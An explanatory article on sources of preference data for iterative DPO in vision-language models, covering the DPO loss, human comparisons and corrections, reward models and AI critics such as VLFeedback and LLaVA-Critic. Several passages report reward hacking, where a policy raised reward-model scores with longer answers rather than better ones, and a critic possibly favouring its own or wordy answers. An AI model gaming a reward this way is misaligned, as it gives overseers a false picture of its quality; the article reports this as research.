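# Sources of preference data for iterative direct preference optimisation in multimodal models

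## What is iterative direct preference optimisation, and where do its pairs come from?

Iterative direct preference optimisation (iterative DPO) trains a generative model on comparisons between answers, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model answers each question several times, a judge picks a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The next round uses new answers from the trained model. Researchers developed the method on text-only language models and later applied it to vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Much of the work on vision-language models aims to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that the image does not support.

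The judge can be a person, a separate model that scores answers, the model being trained, or a program that compares an answer with a known solution. Published results rarely show which judge works best, because methods that use different judges usually also get their answers from different sources.

### From imitation to comparison

A typical vision-language model has three parts (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*). A visual encoder turns the image into vectors, a connecting module maps those vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of the early work on preference pairs starts from LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) built from an existing image encoder, a single projection matrix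 and the open language model Vicuna. They trained the projection alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the projection and the language model together on 158,000 question-and-answer examples.

That last stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each example, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target answer, summed over its tokens, so the model learns to imitate the answers, including any mistakes in them. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the pictures, and some of the examples do not match them. The loss also carries no information about bad answers. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried cleaning the data. They discarded 30, 50 or 70 per cent of it according to a learned quality score and fine-tuned on the rest, but performance on their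 hallucination test hardly changed. They suspected that the lack of a negative signal was the cause, though they allowed that their scoring model may have been too weak.

A preference pair, which supplies the negative signal, consists of two answers to the same image and question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. One of Sun and colleagues' test questions is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the picture shows a parked motorcycle with no rider. "A woman" would be a natural rejected answer, and a natural chosen answer would point out that nobody is riding the motorcycle.

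### The loss

To learn from pairs, a method needs some link between "this answer won" and a quantity that training can change. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the image and question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r^*(x,y)$ for an unobserved score of how good an answer is. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

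where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in scores counts. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 62 per cent.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) to earn a high reward. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy, restrains the change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

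$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a question and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big),$$

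averaged over the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the restraint: the larger it is, the less the policy has to move to satisfy a pair. The quantity $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is positive if the policy now gives the answer more probability than the reference does. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

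Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely.

| | Start of training | Partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen answer | 0 | +2 |
| Log-ratio of rejected answer | 0 | −3 |
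| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 |
| Implied probability that the chosen answer wins | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.378 |

The gradient weight is $\sigma$ of the negated margin, or one minus the implied probability. It scales how much a pair affects the parameter update. A pair that the policy already orders correctly gets less weight, while a pair with a negative margin gets a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause a language model to degenerate.

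DPO can satisfy a pair by lowering the probability of the rejected answer more than that of the chosen one. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5, although the chosen answer has become less likely than it was. *3D-Properties* (2024) warns that an excessive fall in the likelihood of rejected answers can degrade the model. For this reason, some recent methods, including the one in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

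### One round, step by step

Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure for collecting one fixed set of pairs and training on it. The loss does not require repeating these steps, but the iterative version repeats them. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear multimodal example.

1. The current policy answers each image and question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Xiong and colleagues sample five.
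2. A judge scores the answers or compares them with one another.
3. The best-rated answer becomes the chosen one and the worst-rated becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Xiong and colleagues make one pass through them.
5. The trained model replaces the starting model, and the next round begins. They run three rounds.

Step 3 varies by method. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws up to two pairs at random from those in which one answer outscores the other. The rubric method of 2026 keeps up to four pairs with wide gaps in score.

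Step 5 also determines the reference model. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a text model to explain the internal features of other networks, describes the usual choice. Its first round uses the fine-tuned model as the reference. Its second round uses the model from round one, which also writes the new answers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) follows the same rule, using the model at the start of each cycle as that cycle's reference.

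At the first step of a new round, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every ratio of their probabilities is 1 and every log-ratio is 0. The margin returns to 0, the loss to 0.693 and the weight to 0.5, however far the policy moved in the previous round. With the old reference, the pair in the example would have started the second round with a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378.

Resetting the reference model also lets the model drift further, because the penalty now measures distance from the previous round's model rather than the original. If an answer's log-ratio rises by 2 in each of three rounds, its probability grows by a factor of about 7.4 per round and about 400 overall.

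*Insight-V++* (2026), which applies iterative DPO to visual reasoning, notes that a dataset generated in advance drifts away from the model's own distribution as the parameters change, which weakens training. Iterative DPO generates and labels new answers in every round to limit this drift, but *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) names this repeated work as the method's main drawback.

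### Who wrote the answers, and who ranked them

The "source of preference data" can mean who or what wrote the two answers, or who or what decided which was better. Existing classifications tend to record one label for both. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) sorts data by whether it comes from human annotators, closed models, open models or the target model itself. The main results table in *RLAIF-V* has a single feedback column, which lists "human" for both LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues' model) and RLHF-V, although people ranked answers for LLaVA-RLHF and rewrote them for RLHF-V. The same column labels the HA-DPO method "rule", while Yang and colleagues group it with methods in which a human or AI expert corrects the model's answers.

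A preference pair is on-policy if its answers were sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. A pair can also mix the two, and *3D-Properties* describes combining an off-policy chosen answer with an on-policy rejected one as prevalent in industry. The label depends on which model is being trained, so answers sampled from LLaVA are on-policy for LLaVA but off-policy for any other model later trained on them.

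Yang and colleagues instead count an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability $\epsilon$, whoever wrote it. The two definitions usually agree, but they disagree on the data used in Yang and colleagues' own method. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, corrects the model's answers. The model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the corrections, and DPO starts from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning makes the corrections on-policy by probability, although they are still off-policy by origin because GPT-4V wrote them.

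They adopted this detour because they think DPO can barely learn a chosen answer that the reference would almost never produce. The KL penalty grows without limit if the policy gives real probability to an answer whose reference probability tends to zero. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so this is a limiting case, but very low probabilities cause a similar problem in practice. Suppose the reference gives a rewritten answer a log-probability of −200 and one of its own samples −60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight falls to 0.05 once the two log-ratios differ by about 29. Even if that whole difference came from raising the rewritten answer, its log-probability would reach only −171, and the model would still practically never produce it. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion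 about the model's original hallucinations, which keep much of their probability after off-policy training. This argument does not cover how far training on one rewritten answer shifts other answers that share most of its words.

With both choices in view, the sources sort as follows.

| Source | Who writes the answers | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A model, often the one about to undergo training | A person |
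| Human corrections | The model writes the rejected answer; a person edits it into the chosen one | The edit itself |
| Human-preference reward model | In iterative DPO, the policy | A numerical score learned from human comparisons |
| AI critic | The policy, or a collection of other models | Another vision-language model |
| Self-judging | The policy | The policy or a copy of it |
| Deliberately corrupted answers | A dataset or a stronger model writes the chosen answer; added errors make the rejected one | The corruption itself |
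| Checks against known answers | Usually the policy | Agreement with the solution |

The first preference pairs for multimodal models came from human comparisons. Sun and colleagues collected about 10,000 comparisons of answers from their own fine-tuned model, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) provides more than 120,000 ranked pairs. In *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected hallucinated passages, which gives a precise signal but means the chosen answer is partly written by humans.

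People could rank new answers in every round, but this is expensive, so a reward model scores them instead. Once trained on a set of comparisons, it can score any number of new answers. Its training data can come from several sources. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model trained on two sets of preference data. For the first, annotators used a five-point scale to rate answers sampled from ByteDance's best in-house models. The second came from checking answers to questions with known solutions. Correct answers ranked highest, followed by wrong answers in the right format, then wrong answers in the wrong format.

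An AI critic is a vision-language model that scores or compares answers, often with written reasons. The term "AI feedback" can cover pairs whose answers come from different sources. Xiong and colleagues' critic ranks new samples from the policy, whereas in the VLFeedback dataset GPT-4V rated answers written by twelve existing models. Self-judging needs no outside model. In one version of *RLAIF-V*, the 12-billion-parameter model OmniLMM both writes and judges the answers.

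The remaining two sources need little or no judgement. POVID, as Yang and colleagues describe it, uses a reference answer as the chosen one and adds hallucinations to it to produce the rejected one. This makes it certain which answer is better, but the model did not make the errors itself. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) adds that reward models trained on such pairs learn to recognise the editing and generalise poorly. It also criticises pairs built by checking final answers, because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

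A method can also corrupt the image. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model answer twice, once with an enlarged crop of the relevant region added and once with that region partly erased, and treat the first answer as chosen. They call these pairs on-policy by definition, since the model wrote both answers. But it wrote them for altered inputs, and either answer may be less likely given the original image. They filter pairs by the gap between the two answers' reference probabilities, which removes some of the extreme cases.

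A fair test of judges would sample answers from one model to one set of questions and vary only the ranking. Iterative DPO allows this only in the first round. From the second round on, each judge ranks answers from a model trained on that judge's earlier rankings, so the models producing the answers differ even if every judge started with the same model and questions.

### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in comparisons of these sources. In four of them, a GPT model grades the answers. Xiong and colleagues adapted the grading prompts from those four to build their critic's training data, so the critic's success on them is partly due to having already learned their grading criteria.

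- LLaVA-in-the-Wild, from Liu and colleagues, has 60 questions on 24 varied images. Text-only GPT-4 reads a human-written description of the image and rates the answer against one that GPT-4 produced from that description. The score is the ratio of the two ratings as a percentage, so it can exceed 100.
- WildVision-Bench, from Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, has 500 questions from real users. GPT-4o compares each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. The resulting ranking of models has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from human votes. Agreement on single answers is looser: the earlier GPT-4V matched about 78 per cent of votes that had a clear winner.
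- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucination. Text-only GPT-4 grades each answer with the help of a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents. Short or evasive answers can score well.
- MM-Vet, from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MM-Vet*, tests six abilities, among them reading text and arithmetic, with 218 questions on 200 images. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a known answer.
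- Object HalBench measures hallucinated objects in detailed image descriptions. It gives the percentage of answers that contain any such object and the percentage of mentioned objects that are not there. Lower is better on both, and neither figure is a GPT model's grade for quality.

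## How do human preferences become training pairs?

People can make a preference pair by comparing two answers, by correcting one answer to produce the other, or by ranking a larger set and writing down their reasons. The comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF and the rankings in *MM-RLHF* each trained a reward model that can label answers in later rounds. But the corrections in *RLHF-V* were used directly for DPO, so another round on fresh answers would need more human editing.

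### Comparing answers

Sun and colleagues held back 60,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and fine-tuned a model on the rest, along with 122,000 examples from datasets with human annotations. The fine-tuned model then wrote new final answers for 10,000 of the held-back conversations. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and first decided which answer had fewer hallucinations. If they called that a tie, they chose the more helpful or less incorrect answer. An accurate answer should therefore beat a more detailed one that contains a hallucination. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

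The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that a linear layer turns the embedding of the last token into a single number. It starts from the weights of the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model and scores answers for both a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter policy. Its loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

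where $r_\phi$ is the score and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is the DPO loss with a learned score in place of $\beta h(y)$. As before, only the difference between two scores counts, so a score is only meaningful next to the score of another answer to the same question.

Sun and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning, not DPO. Their early runs showed reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. The reward model was initialised from a model that hallucinated, and it sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. The policy could also raise its score by writing longer answers. Researchers working on text models had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons during training. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much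 better at spotting visual errors.

The reward model received extra facts along with each question and answer. For images from COCO, a collection of photos with human-written captions, these facts were five captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset whose annotators explain their answers, they were the written explanations. The comparisons stayed the same, but the reward model had the extra facts both when it trained on the comparisons and when it scored new answers.

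Two more terms in the reward followed simple rules. The first gave 2 points for a correct choice on questions with a known answer and nothing for a wrong one. The second was the number of tokens in the answer, divided by a maximum of 896 and multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient was −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions, so a description of 224 tokens lost 10 points. For complex reasoning it was +2.5, which slightly favoured longer answers.

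Sun and colleagues tested the resulting models on MMHal-Bench and on LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about COCO photographs with the same kind of GPT-4 grading as LLaVA-in-the-Wild. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, reinforcement learning against the plain reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. With the added facts, the scores reached 94.1 and 2.1 respectively. Sun and colleagues conclude that the facts reduce hallucination, but this is doubtful because the share of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination rose from 67 to 68 per cent after reinforcement learning, and from 55 to 57 per cent for the larger policy. The higher scores probably reflect more informative answers. The version with added facts also included the correctness rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

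The same comparisons can supply labels for DPO. *MM-RLHF* trained a new reward model on them, starting from the more recent LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and used it to rank answers for DPO pairs. A reward model that depends on added facts is harder to reuse this way because it cannot score answers about an image until someone has supplied a caption or explanation.

### Correcting answers

Two long answers can be hard to rank when each has strengths and flaws. *RLHF-V* illustrates this with descriptions of a clock tower. Even if annotators agreed on the better description, the model could not learn from their choice what time the clock shows.

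A ranking is also hard to learn from, because the two answers differ in many ways that have nothing to do with why one of them won. *RLHF-V* splits the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people actually prefer, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to be more common in winning responses, such as frequent use of certain words, and learning it leads a model towards reward hacking. $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing, which does not mislead the model but increases the amount of data it needs.

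RLHF-V collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model, and asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated passages. The aim was for the original and corrected answers to differ only in the behaviour people prefer, $Y_p$. The edited answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Of the corrections, 41 per cent concerned objects, 20 per cent positions and 17 per cent numbers. The rest concerned attributes, actions and other details.

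Such pairs give a focused signal because of how the DPO loss compares answers. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each term depends on the tokens before it. The two answers are identical up to the first correction, so their terms up to that point cancel exactly in the margin. Words they share after the correction do not cancel exactly, because they follow different text, but the pair still contains far less unrelated variation than two separately written answers would.

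The team also changed the loss to put more weight on the corrected passages. In place of the usual log-probability, it uses

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|,$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of corrected tokens and $y_{<i}$ the text before token $i$. The team set $\gamma$ to 5. In an answer with 80 unchanged and 10 corrected tokens, the corrected ones then carry 50/130 of the weight, or 38 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if all tokens counted equally.

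This weighting made little difference. On the team's own test of 146 questions, human annotators found hallucinations in 55.5 per cent of answers from the model trained with the weighted loss and 57.5 per cent from the one trained with ordinary DPO, a gap of three answers. The ordinary DPO model made fewer errors about numbers.

The corrections themselves mattered more, but they account for only about half of the fall in answers with hallucinations. Muffin initially hallucinated in 74.7 per cent of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions with human answers, reduced this to 65.1 per cent, and training on the corrections then reduced it to 55.5 per cent. Only the corrections reduced the rate of hallucinated objects, which rose from 33.6 to 34.3 per cent after fine-tuning and then fell to 21.9 per cent.

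To compare corrections with rankings, the team replaced its data with 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. Training on 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. The team attributes this to the corrections' clearer labels and more direct feedback. However, the rejected answers in the corrections came from Muffin, while both answers in each comparison came from a LLaVA model. The corrections were thus closer to Muffin's own mistakes, which could explain part of their advantage.

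The team later announced a larger version of the dataset, with about 5,700 corrections, on the project's code page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It includes answers from several other models and images of artworks, landmarks and text in scenes. This makes the data more varied, but most of the rejected answers will be off-policy for any one model that trains on it.

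### Ranking answers and explaining why

Both of these datasets concentrate on hallucination, while *MM-RLHF* covers a wider range of tasks. It samples about 30,000 questions from 10 million examples grouped by image similarity. Roughly 24,000 questions concern images, 4,200 concern videos and 2,000 test safety. The image questions include conversation, mathematics, charts and reading text.

Strong existing models wrote the answers, which for images were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, gave brief reasons, and then ranked all the answers to each question. Eight specialists in multimodal research checked quality. Every two answers with different ranks form a pair, so four answers with no ties give six pairs.

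Ties would produce no pairs, so when all the answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one. When all were equally good, they added errors to make a worse one. The dataset therefore contains some human-written and some deliberately corrupted answers as well as ranked ones.

The team argues that current models cannot replace human annotators. In one example, a geometry question did not give enough information to calculate the length it asked for. GPT-4o, acting as annotator, gave first place to an answer that attempted the calculation and got it wrong. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution and said so in their ranking.

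The MM-RLHF reward model, which starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, learns from both the annotators' rankings and their written reasons, whereas a standard reward model would use only the rankings. It first writes a critique of an answer and then uses the critique to score the answer. The annotators' notes were accurate but too short to be good training material, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new claims. The training loss combines the negative log-probability of the expanded critique with the same pairwise loss that Sun and colleagues used. The scoring part reads the expanded human critiques during training, but in use it has to rely on critiques that the model writes itself.

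The team tested several versions on 170 held-out pairs from its own dataset. Under the stricter of its two measures, a prompt counts as correct only if the model correctly orders every pair of answers to it.

| Version of the reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Prompts with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' short notes | 79% | 57% |
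| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Human critique supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

GPT-4o also scored 50 per cent on the stricter measure. The published percentages fit a total of only 46 prompts, so the increase from 50 to 57 per cent represents three prompts. Even that increase is uncertain, because at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The overall score for the version without critiques implies 23 correct prompts, but its category results add up to 26, the same number as for the version with short notes.

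Critiques helped most with long answers, where the number of fully correct prompts rose from four to ten out of ten. On multiple-choice and short-answer questions, the final version got one fewer prompt right than the version without critiques. Writing out the checks may help more with long answers because they have more details to check. Averaging scores over several sampled critiques made the results worse because an occasional bad critique distorted the average.

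In the last row of the table, the model scores well when given a human critique, which suggests that its weak point is writing good critiques itself. But the human critiques come from the same annotation process as the rankings, so they may reveal which answer the annotators preferred. The 87 per cent score could therefore overstate how well the model would do with an equally accurate critique from an independent source. Even with human critiques, the model ordered every pair correctly on only one in six safety prompts.

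In the team's main DPO experiments, people had already decided the order of each pair, and the reward model only adjusted its influence. The method sets

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, $\beta_0$ is 0.1, and $w$ and $k$ are both 0.5 by default. A score gap of 2 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and no gap can push it above 0.15. At the start of training, the size of the update is proportional to $\beta$, so pairs with a clear winner have more effect.

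The reward model can also rank the answers itself. In a separate experiment, LLaVA-OneVision-7B sampled eight answers to each question, and reward models ranked them to create DPO pairs. These pairs produced a weaker model than the human rankings did, although the human-ranked answers also came from stronger models.

### Cost, disagreement and coverage

Human ranking takes a lot of time. The MM-RLHF team gives two average times for a question with long answers, six minutes and just over eight. For the 9,575 such questions about images, that comes to between 960 and 1,280 hours. If people compare answers two at a time, the work also grows quickly with the number of answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* that $K$ answers need $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so five answers need ten.

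The resulting labels can contradict one another. Zhang and colleagues had people and GPT-4V compare answers from three models in all three pairings. About 14 per cent of the human results and about 11 per cent of GPT-4V's were circular, meaning that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Random choices would produce circular results 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

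If three answers are evenly spaced in quality and a judge prefers each one to the next-best with a probability of 71 per cent, then under the Bradley-Terry model the judge will produce a circle about 14 per cent of the time. The human result is therefore what one would expect if the answers were close in quality and the annotators often made mistakes or changed their minds. GPT-4V's lower figure does not show that it judged more accurately, because a judge that always preferred the longest answer would never produce a circle.

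A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all three results appear equally often in the training data, the best it can do is give the answers equal scores. MM-RLHF asked annotators for a complete ranking. This rules out circular preferences, but it makes inconsistency harder to see without making the underlying judgements more reliable.

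Instructions can also confuse annotators. One worked example that Sun and colleagues gave to crowdworkers has two answers about a sleeping cat. The first answer is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation below describes the first as containing a hallucination and the second as accurate.

Annotators can still disagree when the criteria are specific. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test set covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote a specific criterion for each comparison, and three people then judged the two answers by it. The team discarded 23 per cent of the items because the criteria were invalid and another 15 per cent because the judgements conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

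Jin and colleagues built their 317,000 training pairs by combining existing datasets with 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o wrote a preference and chose the answer that fitted it, rather than by collecting human labels on that scale. The largest group of image pairs comes from RLAIF-V, which AI models labelled.

Preference data can also cover too narrow a range of tasks. Sun and colleagues' comparisons mostly involve conversations about everyday photographs, and the *MM-RLHF* team found that reward models trained on such data gave poor guidance on mathematics and charts. The team's own dataset is broader, but according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), the same few models wrote all the answers and the better models won more often, so a reward model can learn to recognise their style. A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs ordered 94.7 per cent of pairs correctly on the MM-RLHF test, but only 51.2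 per cent on another benchmark, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

*DT2IT-MRM* avoids this shortcut in most of its new pairs by taking both answers from the same model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. It also reuses human preferences from existing datasets, in which people chose between two computer-generated pictures for the same description. The reward model receives both pictures and the description. A sentence naming the preferred picture is the chosen answer, and the opposite sentence is the rejected one. This produced 133,000 pairs without new human labelling.

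Older preference data needed cleaning before it was useful. When the team added five public datasets, including MM-RLHF, to its own data, the reward model's average accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 79.4 to 75.5 per cent. After cleaning, it rose to 80.5 per cent. To clean the data, the team used votes from several reward models to find doubtful labels and reversed the half that the votes contradicted most strongly. The team's own reward model then checked every pair, and a group of vision-language models voted again on those where it disagreed with the label. A human ranking stayed in the training data only if at least one of these model checks supported it.

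## How does an AI critic turn a model's answers into training pairs?

An AI critic can score each answer against written criteria, as GPT-4V did to create the VLFeedback dataset. It can also compare answers in pairs, as the open model LLaVA-Critic does, or check the statements in an answer one at a time, as in RLAIF-V. Human evaluators agreed most often with RLAIF-V's pairs, but its checks cover only factual accuracy. VLFeedback and LLaVA-Critic also try to measure helpfulness, which is harder to judge.

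VLFeedback's answers are mostly off-policy, while LLaVA-Critic and RLAIF-V rank new samples from the policy.

### Rating answers from twelve models

For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) gathered about 82,400 questions and instructions on 67,000 images. About half come from LLaVA's synthetic conversations and a larger dataset of the same kind. The rest include questions about medical images, questions about text in pictures, and 2,127 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The team picked at least four models at random from a pool of twelve to answer each question. The pool contained GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat, four versions of LLaVA and six other open models.

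GPT-4V then received the image, the question, four answers and a set of guidelines in a single request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and gave a reason for each rating. For visual faithfulness, 1 means the answer is significantly inaccurate and 5 means it accurately reflects the image. The ethics rating covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

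In each pair, the answer with the higher average across the three ratings is preferred, and pairs with equal averages are dropped. Four answers to every question would give about 494,000 pairs if there were no ties. The dataset has 399,400, which suggests that roughly a fifth of the pairs were ties.

Averaging the ratings lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. If two answers have the same ethics rating, an answer with a 5 for helpfulness and a 3 for faithfulness ties with one that has a 4 for both. Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, used helpfulness only to break ties. The ethics rating rarely separates two answers, because nine of the twelve models average above 4.6 on it.

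A single mistake about the image can make the critic prefer the wrong answer, which reverses the pair. In one example, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer correctly says there is and the other says there isn't, but GPT-4V missed the clock and preferred the second answer.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Ethics | Visual faithfulness | Average | Result |
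|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no such clock | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | Chosen |
| There is, on the right | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | Rejected |

All the human annotators disagreed with this result. GPT-4V also gave both answers full marks for helpfulness, although they contradict each other. In a second example, however, it lowered the helpfulness score for an apparent error, giving a short answer about a cow and a calf in a barn a 1 because it detected no calf. The chosen answer was a long, rambling description that, according to the annotators, invented tags on the cows' ears. All of them preferred the short answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

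GPT-4V may favour its own answers when it acts as the critic. It gave them an average of 4.70 across the three criteria, compared with 3.95 for the next model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4V was probably the strongest model in the pool, so its lead does not prove bias, but ratings from GPT-4V alone cannot show how much of the lead it deserved. If four models answer each question, GPT-4V wrote one of the two answers in about one pair in six. Most of those pairs train the model towards GPT-4V's style as well as its accuracy.

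Li and colleagues used the data to train Qwen-VL-Chat, one of the models in the pool, but little of it is on-policy. By the same arithmetic, Qwen-VL-Chat wrote one of the two answers in about a sixth of the pairs and neither answer in the rest.

To check the ratings, the team asked people to compare 200 pairs of answers under the same guidelines. GPT-4V agreed with them 76 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. On 200 pairs from the unsafe prompts, the figures were 71 per cent for GPT-4V and 69 per cent between people. GPT-4V therefore seems about as reliable as another human annotator. Its mistakes are less likely to cancel out, though, because a preference for long answers affects every rating in the same direction, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes.

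The main advantage of an AI critic is its low cost. Rating all the answers to one question cost about 0.4 cents, and rating the whole dataset cost roughly $330. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents for a single human comparison.

### Training an open critic

Iterative DPO needs new ratings in every round, but GPT-4V is a commercial service whose owner can change or withdraw it. Xiong and colleagues trained an open replacement, LLaVA-Critic, by fine-tuning the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 judgements on 46,000 images.

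| Type of judgement | Source of the answers | Number | Who decided the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | Mostly VLFeedback's twelve models | 72,800 | GPT-4o |
| Pair with a clear winner | VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| Tied pair | VLFeedback | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pair with a human preference | LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Crowdworkers |
| Pair with a human correction | RLHF-V | 5,700 | Annotators who edited the answer |

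For the single scores, the team took grading prompts from seven benchmarks, adapted those written for text-only graders so that the critic would look at the image, and had GPT-4o apply the prompts to existing answers. Two-thirds of the resulting examples use prompts from the four GPT-graded benchmarks described earlier, but none use the benchmarks' own test questions.

In each of the 20,000 clear pairs from VLFeedback, the two answers' average ratings differ by more than 0.6. Each average comes from three whole-number ratings, so the better answer's total is at least two points higher. In the tied pairs, both answers have the same rating on all three criteria. The team included the tied pairs so that the critic would not learn to turn every trivial difference into a preference.

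The last two rows of the table show that LLaVA-Critic was trained partly on human preferences, so its feedback is not purely AI feedback. These 15,100 preferences make up 13 per cent of the training data and 38 per cent of the pairs. Most come from the 10,000 comparisons that Sun and colleagues used to train their reward model. An experiment that compares LLaVA-Critic with that reward model is therefore comparing two judges that share much of their human data.

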